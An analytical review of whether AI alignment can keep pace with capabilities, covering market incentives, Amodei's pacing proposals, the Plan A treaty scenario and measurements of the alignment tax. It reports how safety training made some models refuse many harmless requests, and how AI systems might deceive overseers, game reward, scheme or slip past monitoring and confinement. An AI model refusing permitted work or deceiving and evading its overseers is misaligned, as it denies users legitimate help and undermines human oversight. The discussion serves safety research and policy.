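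An agency with a safer bot has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. The agency gains from those customers, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch. Since every agency makes the same calculation, together they spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. With five agencies, moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and *β* equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas give about 1.5 times as much safety training as would be best for industry profit.

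That is not necessarily too much for everyone else. In this example the firms still do about 3% less safety training than would be best for themselves and consumers together, and even that standard leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers. Adding competitors does not always help, because more firms in the market means lower profits for each, so each finds less safety training worth buying.

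The provider has a weaker incentive because its training makes every firm's product safer, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through fees. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, the provider gets half the gain from each bargain, and *ρ* is one half. As long as the firms also do some training of their own, the provider collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to collect more, but each negotiates separately, and only after the provider has finished its training.

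Frontier companies are the upstream providers in Tsoy's model, so the party with the weakest incentive decides whether the most capable systems are aligned. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more data reliably reduces. He assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful and, in the main version of his analysis, that there is only one provider. His analysis is good evidence that companies will pay to prevent mistakes that embarrass them, but it cannot show what frontier companies would do in a race with one another.

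Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, considers the market argument in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He counts safety and alignment among an AI's capabilities, and finds "some truth" in the idea that people will pay for more of them as they use AI for more important work. But he does not expect the market to deliver them fast enough. He compares AI with commercial aviation, where everyone involved wants planes to be safe, yet it took fifty years to cut deaths per distance travelled by a factor of about a hundred. Barak thinks AI may go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in ten years.

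### Behaviour that nobody checks

Customers and trainers can respond only to the faults they notice. A travel agency will soon drop a chatbot that insults people, but if the chatbot is good at hiding its mistakes, the agency may keep it for years. This is a serious gap in the argument, because an aligned system has to behave well even when nobody is watching.

Sam Marks raised the problem in reply to Belrose and Pope, in the discussion under Byrnes's post. He agreed with them that evolution is a misleading comparison in many ways, and that an AI should have little trouble imitating human moral judgements. Like Cold Takes, he worried that training rewards answers that merely look good to the people judging them. If it does, the AI's understanding of what is good doesn't help. Suppose a person presses a thumbs-up button during training whenever they are happy with an answer. The AI could come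 to value either the person's happiness or the pressing of the button, and it would behave the same either way until it had a chance to get the button pressed by other means.

Marks added that the trouble might start suddenly. An AI that is bad at fooling its overseers loses reward when it tries, so training discourages deception until the AI becomes good enough at it to succeed. A company's methods could therefore fail soon after it had seen several generations of AI improve and taken this as proof that the methods worked.

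Wentworth had described much the same danger in 2020, and it was the failure he most expected. People try different training methods and keep the AIs that seem to do what they want, which selects for AIs that seem aligned, whether or not they are. Customers select in the same way when they choose between products.

Garriga-Alonso answers that scheming by today's models would be visible, because they often write out their reasoning before they act and are not yet clever enough to hide a plot in it unless someone trains them to, and that researchers have never seen them plotting to take over the world. Barak similarly argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that because models show no very significant scheming or collusion, developers can use some models to monitor others. He considers this perhaps the best news in AI safety so far, but warns that if models did begin to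 scheme, developers would find it hard even to measure how aligned they were.

Monitoring can leave behind the misaligned agents that are hardest to detect. In a post on Redwood Research's blog, Westover, Khandelwal and a co-author consider AI agents whose behaviour slowly drifts. Developers catch and correct some of the misaligned agents, but the ones they miss carry on, so undetected misalignment becomes more common over time. More detectors slow this but don't stop it. How much it matters depends on how fast agents drift and how fast detection improves, and the argument alone doesn't establish either rate.

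### Fixing problems as they appear

People who expect alignment by default reply that developers don't have to catch everything at once. Decker compares the work to aviation safety, where engineers have no general theory of why planes crash. When metal fatigue brings a plane down, they start inspecting for it, and they also test new designs and build in backup parts before anything goes wrong. Decker thinks trying to align AI systems that don't exist yet is as pointless as trying to keep flying saucers in the air.

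Decker was arguing against *AI 2040*, a proposal to pause AI at a high level of capability and do alignment research before going further. One reader pointed out that the pause would begin only once very capable systems existed, so researchers would have real systems to work on. That answers the flying-saucer objection, but not Decker's other objection, that alignment research is just capabilities research under another name.

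Transformer quotes Garriga-Alonso as writing that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that no single new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone, because new models need enormous investment, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth. If he is right, a developer has time to learn from each generation's failures before the next generation can do much more harm.

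How much time a company has to fix a fault depends on how quickly it builds new generations of models. Suppose a fault takes six months of use to discover and three more to fix. A company that builds a new generation once a year can fix the fault before the next one. A company that builds one every four months will have finished two more by then, and may have used the faulty model to help train them. Fixing faults along the way also requires that they appear while they are still small, and that a fix for one generation works on the next.

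The laboratory researchers most encouraged by recent models claim much less than Decker does. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that he had never been more optimistic. Simple additions to the training data had almost eliminated one kind of misconduct from Anthropic's models in tests, and he expects safeguards to develop step by step with the models. But he thinks developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, he expects improving alignment to feel like raising the score on an exam that nobody can look at or fully trust. He considers this problem unsolved, and hopes to avoid facing it directly by building an AI that is as good at alignment research as his own team and that the team can trust more than itself.

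Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger takes a similar position. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", but Transformer reports that he thinks the crucial problem is how to oversee systems smarter than people. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak accepts that more capable models have also been more aligned, but he thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the work people are giving these systems. He also doesn't think it is good enough to leave the rest of alignment research to AI.

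All three think alignment takes some extra time. They think it has taken modest work while people can check the results, but they don't know how much it will take once people can't. Leike also warns that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which may leave little time to find out. AI tools could speed up the repairs too, but they will do less to shorten the wait for customers to notice a problem or for courts to decide who has to pay.

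## The views that careful developers can still come first

Alignment may take a lot of extra time. Careful developers will have that time if their rivals wait, either by agreement or because the law requires it, or if their own lead is large enough to let them slow down alone. Several writers think at least one of these conditions is still possible, though none treats it as certain.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

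Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes on this subject in a personal capacity, thinks safe development depends on three factors. The first is safety progress, the ability to make more capable systems safe. The second is risk evaluation, the ability to tell how dangerous the next step would be. The third is capability restraint, the ability to slow down or stop when that step is too dangerous. A company with the first two but not the third would train its next model even though it knew the model was dangerous.

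Carlsmith argues for restraint because safety progress takes time, and developers who don't have enough time at each stage will eventually build something they can't control. AI systems that do alignment research would speed up the work, but they need time too. He thinks that anyone who opposes restraint while admitting that humanity might need it to survive is in effect planning to die if it does turn out to be needed.

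He would rather have safety standards at each new level of capability than a single long pause, and he wants developers to have a realistic way to meet those standards and move on. He doubts that a total ban could last for decades, because many groups could build AI, a new government could take its country out of the agreement, and it is hard to check who is working on better algorithms. He therefore wants alignment research on real AI systems to continue during a slowdown.

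Carlsmith is more hopeful about restraint within a country than between countries, though not very hopeful about either. Governments already demand detailed safety cases for nuclear power and commercial flight, and he thinks they should demand at least as much from a company that could kill everyone if its safety case were wrong. No world government exists to demand this of countries. But frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips from a small group of suppliers, and governments can control that supply. He also uses a simple game-theory model to argue that two rivals who both fear catastrophe may each prefer to wait if the other does.

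### What waiting costs

Even a perfectly run slowdown delays whatever good a safe superintelligence would do. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts only the interests of people alive today. If superintelligence could greatly extend their lives, then with each year of delay some of them die before it can help them. Bostrom concludes that people alive today would gain from a slowdown of a few years at most. In his analysis, the initial level of risk matters less than how fast it falls.

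Carlsmith roughly estimates when delaying superintelligence is worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. He assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future) from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, waiting another year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points.

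Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls over four years of waiting to 15%, 12%, 11% and 10.8%. Each of the first three years cuts the risk by at least one point, which makes waiting worthwhile both for someone who cares most about whether civilisation survives and for someone who counts only the deaths of people now living. The fourth year cuts it by only 0.2 points, which is enough only for the first person. Carlsmith gives a lot of weight to future generations, and he expects that a wise, well-coordinated world would wait several years. But he warns against holding out for a formal proof of safety, because other dangers continue in the meantime and some, such as engineered pandemics, may grow.

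Real slowdowns have other drawbacks. Somebody has to enforce the rules. If alignment research is to continue, somebody also has to decide who may do it and when the next system is safe enough to build. Carlsmith worries most that a slowdown would concentrate power over AI in very few hands and that careful countries would fall behind authoritarian ones. A badly planned slowdown could also provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. Chips and ideas might accumulate during the slowdown, so that capabilities would jump when it ended, leaving society no time to adapt.

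He concedes that even if the danger from misalignment were serious, these costs could outweigh the benefits of every available form of restraint. He therefore argues mainly that countries should be able to slow AI development, and leaves open when they should do so. He also disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to abandon technical work and push only for restraint, because a slowdown is worth much less if nobody uses it to learn how to make AI safe.

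### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei has proposed a way to slow AI development. In his September 2026 essay, he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thought every frontier company should treat as if it had happened to them.

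When people called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the time. The models of that period were too weak to scheme or carry out cyberattacks, and studying their alignment seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough that researchers can learn from how they go wrong. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four things he wants companies to do with extra time: run their training and monitoring more carefully, improve alignment methods, learn to understand what happens inside models, and build tests that a clever model can't evade.

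In the first of his three steps, outside evaluators would have the access of an employee, much as some bank supervisors do. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, and they could publish their findings, within limits on confidential material. The second step, common limits among companies in democratic countries, may break competition law, so governments would have to grant limited exemptions. The third, an agreement with authoritarian governments, has to deal with the possibility that one side secretly breaks it.

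In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned this into an outline for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they started to train a frontier model or use one internally, not just before a release. They would also report serious incidents.
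2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to let them in.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without any human involvement.
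5. **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could stop a model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety.

The pacing principle would come close to making alignment-first development compulsory, but its effect depends on the thresholds, and Amodei proposes no values for them. He wants the law to be compulsory because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger everyone. American states could pass stricter laws, and companies that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

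Anthropic also announced measures of its own, which Amodei calls experiments, not permanent commitments. It postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident prompted the delay. The company moved staff from capabilities work to alignment and security, and says it fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said this wait could grow.

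### How much time the waiting periods would gain

Some critics thought fourteen days was absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 after the second essay, and he himself wants the car to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his own view, that Anthropic would build six more generations of Claude between the take-off of recursive self-improvement and the level of capability he fears, so six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

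The delay would be shorter still, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. If each new model makes research twice as fast as the one before, 14 days of work with the old model equals 7 days with the new one, so the company loses only 7 days per generation, or 42 days over six generations. On the same assumptions, the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the company by six to nine months, which is less than the extra year or two he hopes for. The delay could still reach a year or two if new models sped up research much more, if the agency extended the wait, or if the thresholds also held models back.

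The legal version would also make OpenAI wait, so Anthropic would not have to use up its own lead.

Other critics reject pacing altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and Häggström disagree more about whether a moderate slowdown is enough than about whether speed is dangerous. Whether it is enough depends on how much extra time alignment takes.

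### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A", describes a much longer slowdown. It was published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group that became famous for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that ended in extinction or in permanent rule by a few people. *AI 2040* has six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Ryan Greenblatt. They offer Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but America and China agree to delay it until 2040.

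Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario but is not one of its listed authors, explains how in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. They then track down existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. Finally, they move the chips to licensed sites where each side can send auditors and install equipment that monitors what the chips are doing. Alexander says this equipment would take one or two years to develop.

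The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. They assume that each side hides the remaining 1.5% and uses it to train the most dangerous AI it can. They calculate that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason Plan A has a deadline. If inspectors missed 5% of the chips instead, a secret project would have more than three times the computing power, and the deadline would presumably come sooner.

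The agreement might not last either. Alexander points to the START nuclear treaties, which held for a few decades before Russia suspended its part in 2023, and to the Iran nuclear deal, which he says barely survived two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make a secret project easier every year. To reduce the damage if the agreement collapses, Plan A gives each country a way to destroy data centres the other built after signing. Otherwise, the race would resume with far more computing power than when it stopped.

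The two countries raise the permitted level of capability together until the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts, and then pause there while those systems work on alignment. The systems may not be trustworthy at first, so people keep them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Researchers first use the systems to develop AIs that won't fake their alignment research, and then have billions of those work on alignment. The pause comes before anyone builds a superintelligence because the authors don't think this confinement would hold one.

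Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, happens at 5–20%. Kokotajlo gives it roughly a 15% chance of ending in total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. These figures imply a chance of about 4–17% that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. They are judgements, but they make Plan A weak evidence that aligned AI will probably come first. Its authors think the world is heading for something worse, but Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that they consider it worth recommending what would be good even if their audience probably won't listen.

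### Objections to Plan A

The most detailed published critique came from a consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to find faults in the drafts and then invited to publish his remaining objections. He complained that Plan A is an optimistic mixture of forecast and recommendation, so readers can't tell whether the authors want an event or merely consider it the best that politics would allow. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and they hand over control in 2040. He thought this was far too quick for ordinary people to understand and agree to, and had advised the authors to remove the dates.

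He also thought the authors had exaggerated the race between America and China. He argued that powerful AI will disrupt politics inside both countries, and that leaders who fear for their own position may become cautious without a treaty. If safety advocates keep describing the two countries as natural enemies in a race, they may help to create one. He wanted any treaty to build on existing domestic regulation, partly because a deal imposed from above could help a government tighten its control at home. Kokotajlo has since moved some way towards this view. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He believes Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that slowing America would slow China too.

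The consultant's third objection was that Plan A too readily assumes a sudden leap in AI capabilities. AI has done astonishingly well on tests but has changed the world much less than people would have predicted from the scores, and he expects this gap to continue. Kokotajlo replied that he has a long record of fairly accurate predictions and that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* forecast. He added that using AI to speed up AI research is itself an effect on the world, and probably the most important one. This last point is a strong reply on the question of who builds dangerous AI first, because a company could automate its own research long before AI had changed most offices. But if the consultant is right about the pace, developers have more time to work on alignment, even without a treaty.

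In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, some readers doubted that controlling chips would be enough. One argued that researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict the publication of new ideas, whereas Plan A requires companies to publish them. Another replied that most progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, and that Plan A does try to slow that progress. A third pointed out that secrecy is also dangerous, because if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other's knowledge. The first reader's objection is still serious, because inspectors can't track ideas the way they can count chips.

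### Burning a lead

A developer that is far enough ahead can slow down, work on safety, and still finish first. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". It is quick to arrange, needs no treaty, inspectors or agreement from others, and avoids much of the concentration of power that comes with enforcing a slowdown on everyone. But the developer can't gain more time than the length of its lead.

A company can also slow down knowing that it will fall behind, which Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race. It might do this because it refuses to risk destroying humanity, even if somebody else will take that risk. It would then have more resources for safety research, and it could share that research with everyone. But the companies still racing would be as dangerous as before unless they used the research.

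Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for keeping the lead in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. He expects superintelligence to give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, so he fears that if America slowed down, China would catch up and take that advantage. He also thinks that with a lead of a year or two, America could use some of that time to work on alignment at the most dangerous stage, while a lead of two months would hardly let it slow down at all. He wanted AI companies to guard their secrets much better, because a rival could close the gap by stealing a model.

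Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest if China would keep racing whatever America did. If China would also slow down, America could slow down without giving China an advantage, and the consultant's warning about treating a race as inevitable applies to Aschenbrenner even more than to Plan A. The argument also doesn't show that the leader should never slow down, since a lead helps alignment only if the leader is willing to give up some of it.

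Some plans combine a lead with an agreement. Carlsmith describes Amodei's 2024 proposal for an "entente", in which a group of democracies would use rewards and pressure to bring other countries into a worldwide system for governing AI. The democracies' lead would give them benefits they could offer or withhold. Carlsmith notes that more pressure also raises the risk of conflict, possibly including war between great powers.

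### The race to the top

Anthropic has long justified its place at the frontier by its influence on other companies. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, it said it was making "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies partly on publishing safety methods that other companies can use, and partly on competition for staff.

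Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This probably works well for practices that are visible and require fairly little sacrifice. It is less likely to persuade a rival to give up six months of progress, because the rival might gain some recruits but lose the race.

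The usual objection is that a company can't seek a lead without making everyone go faster. Suppose a careful company is three months ahead and works harder to extend its lead to six. Its rival notices, raises more money, and cuts the lead back to three months. Both companies now reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and the careful one has no more time for safety work than before. Carlsmith makes the same point about a world in which everyone races, including those who want a lead only so that they can use it for safety later.

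Amodei admits the problem, but replies that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and he thinks its record justifies the strategy. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that requires sacrifice, but says that at other times it doesn't. He considers even its best practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies a faster race. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company in second place can still lead others to improve their practices, though its influence is weaker. If so, Anthropic could keep much of its influence while doing less to advance the frontier.

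Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving such choices to Anthropic at all. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks why, in that case, the industry should police itself. Amodei's call for compulsory rules partly answers this objection, but until such rules exist, Anthropic alone decides how much of its lead to give up.

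A country can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival. Amodei therefore wants America to limit China's access to chips and its remote use of data centres. Mowshowitz supports this and thinks America is already far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But Anthropic and OpenAI can't restrict each other's chips, so if neither is far ahead, their extra time has to come from a rule that binds them both. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI asked for common standards so that companies that spend longer on testing don't lose out to faster ones.

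## What alignment costs in performance, money and time

How much a careful company loses to a faster rival depends on the alignment tax, which Leike divides into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is the ability a model loses when its developer aligns it. The development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who judge the model's answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. The best evidence is about performance, since anyone with a copy of a model can test it before and after alignment training.

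### Lost performance

Leike suggests expressing lost performance as extra computing power. Suppose an aligned model solves fewer problems than before, but catches up if it tries each one twice and keeps the better answer. It then uses twice as much computing power, which is a tax of 100%. If it needs four tries on one task in ten and a single try on the rest, the tax is 30%. (Leike puts this case at 40%, because he counts all the computing power spent on the difficult tasks and not just the extra.)

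Leike thinks even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch models. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with safeguards that also hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and attracted more users, though he notes the products also differed in other ways.

The best-known early measurements concern InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues made from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several answers to the same prompt. The team trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that the second would score highly.

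The contractors preferred the resulting model to GPT-3 85% of the time when both models were the same size. But the training made the model worse at reading comprehension, translating from French, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the last step recovered much of the loss. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse on translation and two reading tests.

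Whether alignment training made InstructGPT perform worse therefore depends on the task. Standard tests mostly measure classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' use of the models. More than half of their use was open-ended writing and brainstorming, where following instructions matters a great deal, so for most customers alignment training improved performance.

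### Safety training and reasoning

The problem returned with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a question at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three of these models, each with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They trained each model on 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. In one version of the training data, every reply was a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and in the other, the replies contained long reasoning. The table gives the results for one model, s1.1-32B. The score is its average on two mathematics tests and a test of graduate-level science, and the last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that it answered harmfully.

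| Stage of training | Average score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short replies | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with long replies | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short replies made the model almost harmless but lowered its score by 31 points, more than it had gained by learning to reason. The long replies lowered its score by 7 points, and it still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the prompts. Another model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points on the science test with the long replies, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

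Later work suggests that much of this loss came from the training method. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared retraining a whole model with training only a small add-on, known as LoRA, and leaving the original parameters alone. The study trained three ordinary chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 harmful prompts with safe replies. Full retraining cut Mistral-7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 56.8% to 6.3%. With the add-on, the score fell only to 53.4%, while the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) still dropped from 56.7% to 7.2%. The other two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, lost about a point or less on MMLU and on mathematics. Fully retrained models also often refused harmless requests, so part of the large drop may reflect refusals rather than lost knowledge.

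The wording of the training examples also affects how much performance a model loses. The examples usually come from a different model, so learning from them can pull a model away from its own way of reasoning. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 rewrite the examples in its own words. Training on the original short refusals cut the model's average score on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the rewritten ones cut it to 48.7%, and the model was only slightly less safe than with the originals.

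Two other teams changed the training steps. Each step moves a model's parameters in a direction that may improve safety but damage other abilities. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) first work out which directions leave general abilities intact, then restrict safety training to those. They report almost no loss on seven general tests. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) train on safety and reasoning together. When a safety step would make reasoning worse, they remove the part of the step that would do so. On a 7-billion-parameter model, average safety rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average for mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. When they applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, its MMLU score fell by just over a point.

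However, Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as a drop in reasoning scores, which leaves out wrongly refused requests. They tested for these refusals using harmless prompts that look harmful, like a question about how to kill a computer process. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of these prompts before safety training and 47.7% after it. A separately trained version, whose training data also included harmless prompts to correct the problem, still refused 22.3%. The small loss in reasoning seems to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores printed beside it match that version. These prompts are trickier than most of what people ask, but a company whose model refused even a few more legitimate requests from customers would incur a performance tax in Leike's sense.

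### Young's definition

All of these teams found out what they had lost only after training. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a mathematical definition that might let developers predict the loss. It assumes that a network represents concepts as directions in a space with many dimensions. Shifting the network's internal state in one direction makes it safer, and shifting it in another makes it better at, say, chemistry. The tax rate measures how far these directions overlap:

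*τ* = |*P*(*v*)|²

Here *v* is a vector of length one that points towards safety, and *P*(*v*) is its projection onto the space spanned by the capability directions. The rate is 0 if *v* is at right angles to every capability direction, and 1 if *v* lies entirely within that space.

Young's main result gives the most safety a developer can gain for a given change in capability. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original state, so Young assumes that training can shift it only by a limited distance, *B*. If the safety direction and a single capability direction are at an angle *α*, the limit is

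*S* = *C* cos *α* + sin *α* √(*B*² − *C*²)

where *S* is the gain in safety and *C* is the change in capability, which is negative for a loss.

Suppose *B* is 10 and the angle between safety and chemistry is 120 degrees, so that they partly conflict. The tax rate is then 0.25. A developer who accepts no loss in chemistry can still gain 8.7 units of safety. Gaining the full 10 would require giving up 5 units of chemistry, all for the last 1.3 units of safety. More generally, a developer who accepts no loss of capability can gain *B*√(1 − *τ*) units of safety.

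The rate doesn't show whether an overlap helps or hurts. An angle of 60 degrees also gives a rate of 0.25, but the same 10 units of safety would then improve chemistry by 5. Young allows for this "negative tax", but also says a rate of 1 means that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, which is true only if the two directions are opposite.

A further result is that making a model larger reduces only part of the tax. A network has to fit a huge number of concepts into a limited number of dimensions, so unrelated concepts overlap a little. 100 abilities that have nothing to do with safety add about 0.1 to the tax rate in a model with 1,000 dimensions, but only about 0.01 in one with 10,000. Other overlaps come from the tasks themselves and don't shrink in larger models. Young's example is persuasive writing, which draws on much the same understanding of a reader as manipulation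 does.

Young did not test this on real models, but explains how someone could, by measuring the rate for each ability across a family of models of different sizes and seeing which rates fall towards zero and which level off. The theory describes small changes to a model and its average behaviour. Young expects that making a model safe against people who look for its weak points would be more costly.

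### Money, staff and computing power

The development tax on InstructGPT depends on what one counts. Ouyang and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a whole day. Training the largest InstructGPT model to imitate good answers took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning took 60. Together these are less than 2% of GPT-3's total, but they leave out staff, contractors and failed experiments. Leike's "pretty rough" guess for the whole development cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's. He thought most of this cost would be the same for a larger model, so its share should fall as models become more expensive, unless companies choose to spend more on aligning them.

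Counts of research papers give a broader but less direct measure. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts papers accepted at a set of AI conferences by topic. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts only papers on generative AI, from January 2020 to March 2025. Its wider category of "safety and reliability" includes 255 of 1,272 company papers (20%) and 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14%).

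These percentages can't be compared directly, because the two counts define safety differently and divide by different totals. Neither count measures effort, since a paper by two students counts as much as one that used thousands of chips. Companies also have more reason to publish a safety method than a technique that puts them ahead of their rivals, so the 20% figure probably overstates safety's share of their research.

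In the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She compared investment in safety jobs to a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. Her headcount is a rough estimate, and even an exact one would have to be compared with the number of people working on capabilities to show safety's share of the workforce.

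None of these figures measures the share of a frontier company's current budget, staff or computing power that goes to alignment. Calculating that share would require a rule for whether to count alignment work that also improves the product, such as training a coding agent not to delete failing tests. A company could report a large alignment budget or a tiny one depending on how much of this work it counted. The most useful figure would be what a company spends on alignment beyond what it needs to spend to sell its product.

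Even a large tax might be affordable if AI systems do the alignment research. Leike imagines that the computing power for this research would cost 1% of what it takes to develop the next model. If aligning the systems that do the research added 1,000% to this cost, the total would still be only 11%. This assumes that the tax stays about the same from one generation to the next. If it kept growing, the costs would compound.

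### Delay before release

Alignment training takes several steps, which must be done in order. The developer collects prompts and example answers, trains the model on them, has people compare its answers, trains another model to predict their preferences, runs reinforcement learning, and has people evaluate the result. Most steps need some repetition and debugging. Leike reports that this took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By 2022, the company could produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing much of its data and code.

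Computation takes up very little of this time. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, safety training on eight high-end chips took 10 minutes with the short replies and about 15 with the long ones. Researchers spend the months preparing data, finding out what went wrong and trying again. Leike's figures include the human evaluations at the end, but they don't separate time spent testing for safety from time spent making the model useful.

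A careful company falls behind by less than the total time it spends on alignment, because a rival would have to do most of the same work to turn a raw text predictor into something people will pay for. Only the extra time for more careful training and testing puts the careful company behind. Even that may not slow its progress in capabilities, since one team can train the next model while another prepares the current one for release. But a company that practises alignment-first development can't overlap these two jobs.

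### What a small tax leaves open

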